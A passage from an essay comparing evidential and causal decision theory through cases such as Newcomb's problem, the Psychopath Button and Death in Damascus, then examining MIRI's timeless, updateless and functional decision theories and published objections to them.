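In *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) reports a different reply from Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT. Ahmed thinks the comparison is unfair because the agents are in different situations from the start, since one expects to follow EDT at the second stage and the other expects to follow CDT. Weatherson points out that something similar is true in Newcomb's problem, where the two-boxer expects the opaque box to be empty and the one-boxer expects it to be full. If that kind of difference makes Wells's comparison unfair, it makes the argument from riches unfair too, so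 a defender of EDT can't use this reply against Wells and keep that argument.

Weatherson also describes his own game, in which a chooser sees how a coin lands and says "Up" or "Down", and a demon who has predicted the chooser's strategy tries to guess how it landed. Followers of EDT average 42 units, and followers of Gallow's version of CDT average 127. But the higher average depends on a payoff of 400 available only when the coin lands heads, and the two theories disagree only about what to do when it lands tails. If the payoff of 400 is reduced to less than 60, followers of EDT do better. Long-run wealth therefore seems a poor way to choose between these two theories.

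In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow tries to save some connection between wealth and good choices. Chloe, a two-boxer in his paper, suggests comparing what different choices would earn over the *same* series of games. With a 90% accurate predictor, someone who always takes both boxes averages $101,000 per game, and would have averaged $100,000 by taking one box in those games. Someone who always takes one box averages $900,000, but would have averaged $901,000 by taking both. By this measure, two-boxing is the better choice for both players, by an average of $1,000 per game.

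### Choices that undermine themselves

In some cases, every available choice fails Chloe's test. Suppose a predictor that is right 80% of the time has put $100 behind whichever of two doors it expects the player *not* to choose. Someone who always picks the black door averages $20, but would have averaged $80 by picking the white one. Likewise, someone who always picks the white door would have done better by picking the black one.

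CDT has a similar difficulty with such games, because leaning towards an option changes the agent's credences about what that option would bring. Andy Egan based a well-known objection on this in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007). In his Psychopath Button case, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would prefer a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die. He doubts that he is a psychopath, but is confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

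Let the value be 10 if Paul presses and survives, −100 if he presses and dies, and 0 if he doesn't press. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05, but 0.95 given that he presses. Then

U(press) = 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5

V(press) = 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−100) = −94.5

Not pressing has a U and V of 0, and pressing has a higher U, so Paul should press according to Lewis's formula. Egan thinks this is clearly wrong, and many two-boxers agree. Their view is consistent with two-boxing because pressing doesn't dominate. It is better than not pressing if Paul isn't a psychopath and much worse if he is. The formula's result therefore depends entirely on Paul's credences in the dependency hypotheses, and it uses the credences he has before he learns anything from his own inclination to press.

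James Joyce replied in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012) that Paul shouldn't act on those credences yet. His inclination to press is free evidence about what pressing would cause, and he should take it into account before he acts. As he leans towards pressing, he grows more confident that he is a psychopath, and U(press) falls. If it drops below 0, he starts to lean the other way and it rises again. He settles where the options balance. With p as his credence that he is a psychopath, that happens when

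10(1 − p) − 100p = 0, or p = 1/11.

Suppose his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.04 given that he doesn't press. He then starts out about 1% confident that he will press, and reaches the balance point when he is about 5.6% confident. At that point, both options have a U of 0, and CDT permits either.

Joyce's reply improves on telling Paul to press, but it still permits him to press, which critics think is *forbidden*. If Paul presses, he will immediately be 95% confident that he is about to die. Joyce does not require a choice to look best once the agent has made it. Neither option could meet that requirement here. If Paul settles on not pressing, his credence that he is a psychopath drops to 0.04 and U(press) rises to 5.6.

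The one-boxer in Gallow's dialogue raises another worry. At the balance point in the door game, Chloe has a credence of 0.5 in each door and expects $50 whichever she picks. But if the predictor can foresee her final pick, she will average only $20.

Your initial confidence about what you will do can also matter too much. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) gives an example in which a reliable predictor has left you $10 in Hoboken if it foresaw that you would stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if it foresaw that you would go there. If you begin 75% confident that you will stay, U is 7.5 for staying and 3.75 for going. The step-by-step deliberation that Skyrms described then makes you increasingly confident that you will stay, and you collect the smaller prize. Fusco would also permit going to Secaucus, because once you arrived you would expect to have done better by going.

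Gallow's version of CDT gives the answer Egan wanted. It compares how much worse each option is than the other, given that the agent chooses it. If Paul presses, pressing is worse than not pressing by 94.5. If he doesn't press, not pressing is worse by only 5.6, so he should not press. The theory still recommends two-boxing, because one-boxing is always worse by $1,000. But it reintroduces credences conditional on the option, which Lewis had removed from the formula.

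### Betting on the past

Those remedies don't help with Ahmed's main objection, which uses a case where one option is better whatever the agent's credences are. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie must choose between two bets on a proposition P. P is the proposition that the state of the world on some day in the distant past, together with the laws of nature, determines that she now takes Bet 2.

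| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Take Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Take Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie is certain that the past and the laws determine everything she does, but she believes that she is free. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1, whereas if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. But P depends on what the world was like in 10 million BC, which she can't affect, and Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether P is true or false. According to CDT, she should therefore take Bet 1, even though she is certain that she will lose $1 if she does.

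Adding $10 to every payoff turns this into Newcomb's problem, with $11 in place of the million, $9 in place of the thousand, and the past in place of the predictor. Ahmed still thinks it is a better objection than Newcomb's problem. Many people defend two-boxing, but everyone he has tried the bets on, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", prefers Bet 2, including the causal decision theorists. The case also requires only an agent who believes in determinism, as many sensible people do, rather than a fantastic predictor.

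The problem comes from Lewis's account of counterfactuals. It implies that if Suzie had acted differently, the distant past would have been the same and a tiny violation of the actual laws would have occurred just before her choice. CDT therefore gives weight to her winning $10 on Bet 1, although she is certain she won't. Ahmed says that taking Bet 1 amounts to betting, at ten to one, that the laws of nature will be broken.

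Lewis's main formula may not give Suzie any advice, because it assumes that every option is compatible with every dependency hypothesis. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, quotes Hedden's point that if dependency hypotheses are maximally specific, they may include enough about the past and the laws to entail what the agent does. If they do, some options are incompatible with some hypotheses.

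Sobel and Joyce argued that cases like Suzie's aren't genuine decisions, so CDT can't get them wrong. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, reply with a case where advice is plainly possible. Two people face the same pair of options, and each believes that the past determines their choice. Barbara is practically certain of a hypothesis on which the first option loses 100, and Ian is practically certain of one on which it gains 200. The second option gains either 100 or nothing. Barbara should take the second option and Ian the first, and it would be strange if a theory of rational choice implied nothing about what they should do.

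Sandgren and Williamson's own repair keeps Lewis's dependency hypotheses and adds a step before the calculation. The agent first strikes out any combination of an option and a hypothesis that would certainly break the laws of nature. For each option, the agent then rescales the credences in the remaining hypotheses so they add up to 1, and computes U as before. For Bet 1 only "P is false" remains, so its U is −$1. For Bet 2 only "P is true" remains, so its U is $1, and Suzie takes Bet 2. In an ordinary Newcomb problem the agent strikes out nothing and still takes both boxes.

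This may look like EDT, since the agent ignores outcomes that each choice would be evidence against. Sandgren and Williamson reply that the agent ignores them because trying to bring them about is futile. This distinction is harder to defend when the agent is only 99% certain of what the past determines. If ignoring outcomes requires complete certainty, the agent goes back to taking Bet 1 and will very probably lose. If high confidence is enough, the theory needs a threshold and a reason why a slightly lower credence should change the advice. Sandgren and Williamson leave the question open.

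They also set aside laws that give only probabilities. Ahmed offers another pair of bets for this case. The first wins $3 or loses $1, and the second wins $1 or loses $3. The first again pays more in each column, but under these laws an agent has only a 20% chance of winning the first and an 80% chance of winning the second. CDT still recommends the first bet, which loses 20 cents on average, over the second, which gains 20 cents on average.

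McNamara lets context determine which possible worlds count as nearest. In Newcomb's problem, the relevant question is how much money is in the opaque box, so the agent holds the answer fixed and takes both boxes. Suzie's case raises two questions, one about the past and one about the laws, and she can't hold both answers fixed while she considers each bet. McNamara therefore lets the nearest world vary across all the possibilities she takes seriously. Her credences in the counterfactuals then equal her ordinary conditional credences, and she takes Bet 2. So McNamara's theory gets the right answer in this case by agreeing with EDT, and it relies heavily on his account of which questions are relevant.

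Fusco is replying to a related argument by Adam Elga, who proved that, under certain assumptions, no single set of credences lets a follower of CDT both bet sensibly on a well-supported theory of the laws and take both boxes when the million depends on the distant past. Fusco answers that the agent needn't use the same credences in both problems, because the prizes on offer affect what the agent expects to do and therefore what the agent believes about the past. This reply defends CDT against the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't help in Suzie's case, because U is $9 higher for Bet 1 at every credence in P.

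Agents might also have information about the future. Lewis remarked in *Causal Decision Theory* that foreknowledge is more problematic than Newcomb problems. His formula shows one reason why. Suppose accepting a bet would cause someone to toss a fair coin, and the agent wins $1 on heads and loses $2 on tails. Based on the chances alone, the bet is worth −$0.50. But if a trusted oracle has told the agent that they won't lose any money today, their credence in heads, given that they accept, is 1. Lewis's causal formula uses V(AK), which is computed from such conditional credences, so the oracle's news makes V(AK) $1 instead of −$0.50.

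Gallow argues in *Decision and Foreknowledge* that such cases pose no new problem for CDT. In his view, some of the supposed problems aren't problems, some are problems for theories of what would happen if one acted differently, and the rest are old difficulties in a new form. Sandgren and Williamson are more cautious. If an oracle says you won't survive tomorrow's battle, they allow but don't require you to exclude the outcomes in which you survive.

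## How MIRI built its decision theories against causal decision theory

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit once called the Singularity Institute, studies how to make advanced AI safe. Its researchers took up decision theory to work out what rule a machine should use to make choices. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein argued that people need to answer this question to align smarter-than-human systems with human interests, and that the standard theories don't describe an ideal worth approximating.

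Newcomb's problem is more realistic for software than for people. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) that programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict. An AI system may therefore have to deal with other systems that can predict it, or with programmers who act on forecasts of what it will do.

A program might also be able to rewrite itself. Suppose a program follows CDT and expects to meet Newcomb's predictor next week. Turning itself into a one-boxer now will cause the predictor to fill the box, so by CDT's own standard it should change its rule. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) calls a rule *reflectively inconsistent* if an agent who uses it would prefer to have a different one.

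Some causal decision theorists don't see this as a problem. The rewrite is an act with a good effect, so CDT favours it. Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept the consequence, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, who would themselves rather keep the word "rational" for rules that recommend their own use. What to build is partly a separate question from Lewis's, which was about rational choice. An engineer could agree with Lewis and still build a one-boxing machine, since the engineer acts before the prediction.

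### Lewis and Pearl in MIRI's papers

This literature makes little use of Lewis's 1981 paper. *Timeless Decision Theory* lists no work by him. Yudkowsky relies on Gibbard and Harper and on Joyce's 1999 book for CDT, and on the computer scientist Judea Pearl for the mathematics of causation. Yudkowsky and Soares cite *Causal Decision Theory* three times, for the view that decisions need counterfactuals and not just conditional credences, for the phrase about managing the news, and for the complaint that Newcomb problems unfairly punish rational behaviour. They don't cite *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, where Lewis answered the argument from riches.

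*Cheating Death in Damascus*, a 2017 workshop paper by Soares and Levinstein, cites Lewis's 1981 paper for the idea of managing the news and, together with Joyce's book, for dependency hypotheses. The *Journal of Philosophy* later published the article as Levinstein and Soares (2020).

The 2017 papers both state CDT using Pearl's causal graphs. A graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. To evaluate an option, the agent *intervenes* on the node for the act: they set it to that option, cut every arrow leading into it, and recalculate whatever lies downstream. Everything else keeps its old probability. Pearl writes this as do(Act = a), and the expected utility of an act a is

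U(a) = Σ P(s | do(Act = a)) u(a, s), summing over all states s,

where P is the agent's credence and u(a, s) is the value of doing a in state s.

The formula looks unlike Lewis's, but it is easy to convert. Let z be a full specification of everything that isn't downstream of the act. Intervening on the act leaves the credence in each z unchanged, so

U(a) = Σ P(z) × (the expected value given a and z), summing over all z.

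This is Lewis's formula with z in place of K, and it is closest to Skyrms's version. Lewis's K also covers the agent's uncertainty about what influences what, so an agent who is unsure which graph is right must also average over graphs. A formula in a later draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus* does this.

In the graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's predisposition to the act and to the prediction, which determines what is in the opaque box. Intervening on the act removes the arrow from the predisposition to the act, so the credence that the opaque box contains the million is the same for both options. Two-boxing therefore has an expected payoff $1,000 higher.

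### Intervening on the procedure

Timeless decision theory (TDT) changes where the agent intervenes by treating a decision as the output of an abstract computation that several physical systems might carry out. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither influences the other. A predictor who works out an agent's decision is much like the second calculator. Yudkowsky's 2009 post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* summarizes TDT as choosing as though you controlled the computation's logical output.

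Functional decision theory (FDT) keeps this idea. Yudkowsky and Soares use the term *subjunctive dependence* for the relation between a function's output and anything that would differ if the output did. It includes causal dependence but not mere correlation. In FDT's graph for Newcomb's problem, a node for the output of the agent's decision procedure has arrows to both the act and the prediction. The agent intervenes on that node, so the prediction changes along with the act. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $990,000 under FDT, and two-boxing has one of $11,000.

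These are also EDT's figures, so it's fair to ask whether FDT is just EDT with a more complicated justification. Yudkowsky's "Newcomb's Soda" separates EDT from TDT. Subjects drink one of two sodas, assigned at random. One gives them an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other for vanilla. Those who drank the chocolate soda will receive $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Of the people who choose each flavour, 90% had the matching soda. V(chocolate) is therefore $900,000 and V(vanilla) is $101,000, so a follower of EDT eats chocolate. Followers of CDT and TDT eat vanilla, because the soda doesn't compute or predict anyone's decision.

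The tickle defence might rescue EDT there if the subject could somehow detect the craving, but it can't help in a blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor sends a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and the homeowner will pay, or there are termites and the homeowner won't pay. Once the letter arrives, paying is conclusive evidence that there are no termites, so a follower of EDT pays, however well they know themselves. But people who would pay have termites just as often as people who wouldn't, and they lose an extra $1,000 whenever they have no termites. Followers of CDT and FDT refuse, so MIRI's theories agree with Lewis that managing the news is irrational.

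### Choosing a policy before seeing the evidence

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has access to its own source code and a string of data representing all its memories and observations, and it must choose an output. In the updateless decision theory (UDT) that grew out of this post, the agent uses the credences it had before the evidence came in to pick the best *policy*, a rule that assigns an output to every possible input. It then does whatever the policy prescribes for the input it received, rather than updating on its observations and picking the best act.

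Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a generalisation of UDT and a successor to TDT. FDT's developers prefer the version that chooses policies, but their 2017 papers mostly use a simpler one, in which the agent has a separate node for each possible observation and intervenes on the node for the observation it has made.

FDT differs from both CDT and EDT when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it forecasts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 behind. Followers of CDT and EDT who see both boxes full take both, since the million is no longer in doubt. An agent following FDT leaves the $1,000. If the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent would take both boxes on finding the second one empty, the policy of leaving the $1,000 when both are full is worth $990,010 on average, compared with $11,000 for always taking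 both.

Most people find this answer strange. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a case of Derek Parfit's, in which a driver finds someone dying in the desert and will give them a lift to the city only if she predicts that they will pay her $1,000 on arrival. Many people think that the hitchhiker should pay, though by then the lift is as certain as the million in the transparent box. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people judge the two cases differently because of the framing, and mention that not paying would also betray someone who saved your life. A follower of CDT can use this second suggestion to accept that the hitchhiker should pay and still take both boxes, because a hitchhiker who cares about gratitude or honesty has a reason to pay that has nothing to do with prediction, and there is no such reason to leave money in a box.

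### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper includes a story that suits MIRI's purposes better than Newcomb's problem. A man in Damascus meets Death, who says he will come for him tomorrow. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already decided where he will be, based on a perfect prediction of the man's choice. In Soares and Levinstein's version, survival is worth 1,000 and fleeing subtracts 1.

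Let x be the man's credence that he will stay, which is also his credence that Death will be in Damascus. Then

U(stay) = 1,000(1 − x)

U(flee) = 1,000x − 1

If he is 90% sure that he will stay, U is 100 for staying and 899 for fleeing. As he becomes more confident that he will flee, U rises for staying and falls for fleeing. With the method of deliberation that Joyce applied to the Psychopath Button, his probability of staying settles at x = 0.5005, where the options have equal U and CDT permits either. He may therefore pay to travel to the city where he is certain to die.

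Under FDT, the output of the man's decision procedure determines both where he goes and where Death goes. Staying is worth 0 and fleeing is worth −1, so he stays.

An advantage of 1 is weak support for a theory, but the advantage is much larger in Ahmed's variant. Fleeing is free there, and for 1 the man can buy a truly random coin that will decide where he goes. Death can't predict how the coin will land, so using it gives him an even chance of survival. Its causal expected utility, U, is 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 499. Staying and fleeing have U values of 1,000(1 − x) and 1,000x, which add up to 1,000, so at least one of them is always 500 or more. A follower of CDT therefore declines the coin, knowing that he will die without it. Under FDT, the coin is worth 499 and the other options are worth 0.

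I think this case does more damage to Lewis's formula than any other in MIRI's papers, but EDT handles it as well as FDT does, so it is better evidence against CDT than for FDT. Soares and Levinstein concede that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin, so they add a third destination to make the case work against every standard version.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
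|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Dying on Mount Olympus is worth 500 because the person gets to talk to the gods. Wherever Death is, climbing is worse than going to either city, so followers of CDT go to one of the cities and get 0. Followers of FDT climb and get 500.

Soares and Levinstein consider this verdict much clearer than one-boxing. But as in Newcomb's problem, the agent takes a dominated option because it goes with a better prediction. Anyone who accepted Lewis's argument can repeat it here and say that climbing makes things worse wherever Death has gone. The case will persuade only two-boxers who find, on reflection, that they would climb.

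### What counts as winning

MIRI's researchers judge a decision theory mainly by how well its followers do. *New paper* (2017), MIRI's post announcing *Cheating Death in Damascus*, claims that functional decision theory (FDT) gains more utility than all earlier theories in every case the paper considers. The paper doesn't support this claim, because evidential decision theory (EDT) does equally well in the Olympus case, and a case of Joyce's is a more awkward counterexample.

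In that case, an agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. A brain lesion, which 20% of people have, makes them more likely to shoot but certain to miss. Missing is worth −30, hitting is worth 10, and not shooting is worth 0. On the reading Soares and Levinstein work out, the lesion sometimes overrides the agent's reasoning but doesn't change its conclusion. If the reasoning determines what the agent does, shooting has an expected value of 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so a follower of FDT shoots. Soares and Levinstein concede that people who shoot may end up worse off on average than people who don't, but they attribute this to factors that a follower of FDT can't control.

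This is very close to Lewis's answer that two-boxers are poorer because of something they could do nothing about. Both sides accept that people's results sometimes don't show how well they chose, but they disagree about what an agent's choice controls.

Yudkowsky had tried in 2010 to distinguish fair tests of a decision theory from unfair ones. He agrees that a predictor who rewards people for using a particular method, such as picking the alphabetically first option, proves nothing. In his view, a problem is a fair test if the outcome depends only on what kind of decision the agent makes and not on how the agent reaches it. He calls such problems *decision-determined*. Newcomb's problem qualifies, at least if we ignore a footnote in which Nozick has the predictor leave the box empty for anyone who will decide by tossing a coin. Yudkowsky grants that no rule does better than CDT on a narrower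 class, *action-determined* problems, where the outcome depends only on acts the agent has already performed.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the predictor "doesn't punish rational agents; she punishes two-boxers". This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the predictor is biased against a decision theory. But it doesn't answer Lewis, who said that two-boxers never had a million to take, which would be true however impartial the predictor was. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute only the complaint about unfairness to him, and so leave out the stronger part of his case.

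The 2010 paper is uneven on this. Yudkowsky quotes Gibbard and Harper's remark that irrationality will be rewarded if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality, but he takes it to mean that the predictor "despises rationalists", which isn't what they wrote. He also quotes at length a passage by Joyce that is much closer to Lewis. Joyce's two-boxer, Rachel, admits that she would like to have had the one-boxer Irene's *options*, but denies that this commits her to approving of Irene's choice. Yudkowsky answers that Rachel envies only being the sort of person who takes one box, and that an agent can be that sort of person simply by deciding that way. Lewis would reject the last step because Rachel's opaque box is already empty when she chooses, and taking it alone would leave her with nothing.

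### Objections to functional decision theory

FDT requires an agent to consider what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output. But logic fixes a function's output for a given input, so if the procedure in fact outputs "one box", it is impossible for it to output "both boxes". Lewis's theory of counterfactuals makes every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent trivially true, so it doesn't help here. Pearl showed how to work out causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no such method for logical dependence. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

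Soares and Levinstein draw the arrows by hand in their worked examples, and where they put them can change the verdict. In Egan's Psychopath Button, they assume that being a psychopath is a disposition to make certain choices, so it depends on the agent's decision procedure. On that assumption, Paul refrains from pressing the button. But they note that one could instead treat psychopathy like the lesion, as a condition that bypasses his reasoning. Pressing would then have the same value as under Lewis's formula, and Paul should press.

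The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that there may be no fact about whether two systems run the same procedure. If a foreign calculator displays a minus sign exactly where ours doesn't, it might be computing a different function, or the same one in a notation where the minus sign means "positive". Its circuits don't determine which. A defender can reply that the agent needs only a view about how a forecast would vary with the decision, not strict identity. That seems right for a predictor who has plainly modelled the agent. It helps less with a stranger who reasons in a roughly similar way, and Soares and Levinstein agree that FDT needs a theory of similarity between algorithms that nobody has yet supplied.

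Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the FDT paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. One concerns a blackmailer with a program that will release a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Followers of FDT refuse to pay, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz objects that this is irrelevant to someone who has already been blackmailed, because they can no longer choose to avoid it.

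Yudkowsky and Soares accept the consequence. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000. So the agent should refuse *even when they know* that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost them a million. (If the error rate were above 0.1%, they should pay.)

MacAskill gives an extreme version of this problem. You must take one of two boxes, and the left one is free while the right one costs $100. A predictor, long dead, put a bomb in the left box if she predicted that you would take the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. You can see the bomb, and you have read her note saying that she predicted you would take the right box. Under FDT you should still take the left box and burn to death, unless your death would be as bad as losing about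 $10²⁶, because people whose policy is to take the left box almost never find a bomb there and otherwise save $100.

Defenders of FDT reply that the example describes the one case in a trillion trillion where the policy goes wrong, and that any policy can look terrible if we consider only its worst outcome. This is a reasonable defence of building a machine that follows the policy, or of becoming a person who follows it, before facing the bomb. It is much weaker as advice to someone who is already looking at the bomb, and Lewis's theory was meant to advise people about the choice in front of them.

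Schwarz also describes a case where followers of FDT do worse by MIRI's own standard. A man who follows FDT knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and also followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So he has children and is miserable, while a follower of CDT with the same father has none and is happier. The obvious reply is that the comparison is unfair, because the follower of CDT benefits from having a father who followed FDT. If each man's father had followed the same theory as his son, the follower of CDT would probably never have been born.

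Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar adjustment for a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of an FDT agent. They would compare the FDT agent's results in that game with a CDT agent's results in a matching game built around a copy of the CDT agent. They admit they have no general method for finding the matching game. Without one, their claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals on every fair problem depends on case-by-case judgements about what is fair.
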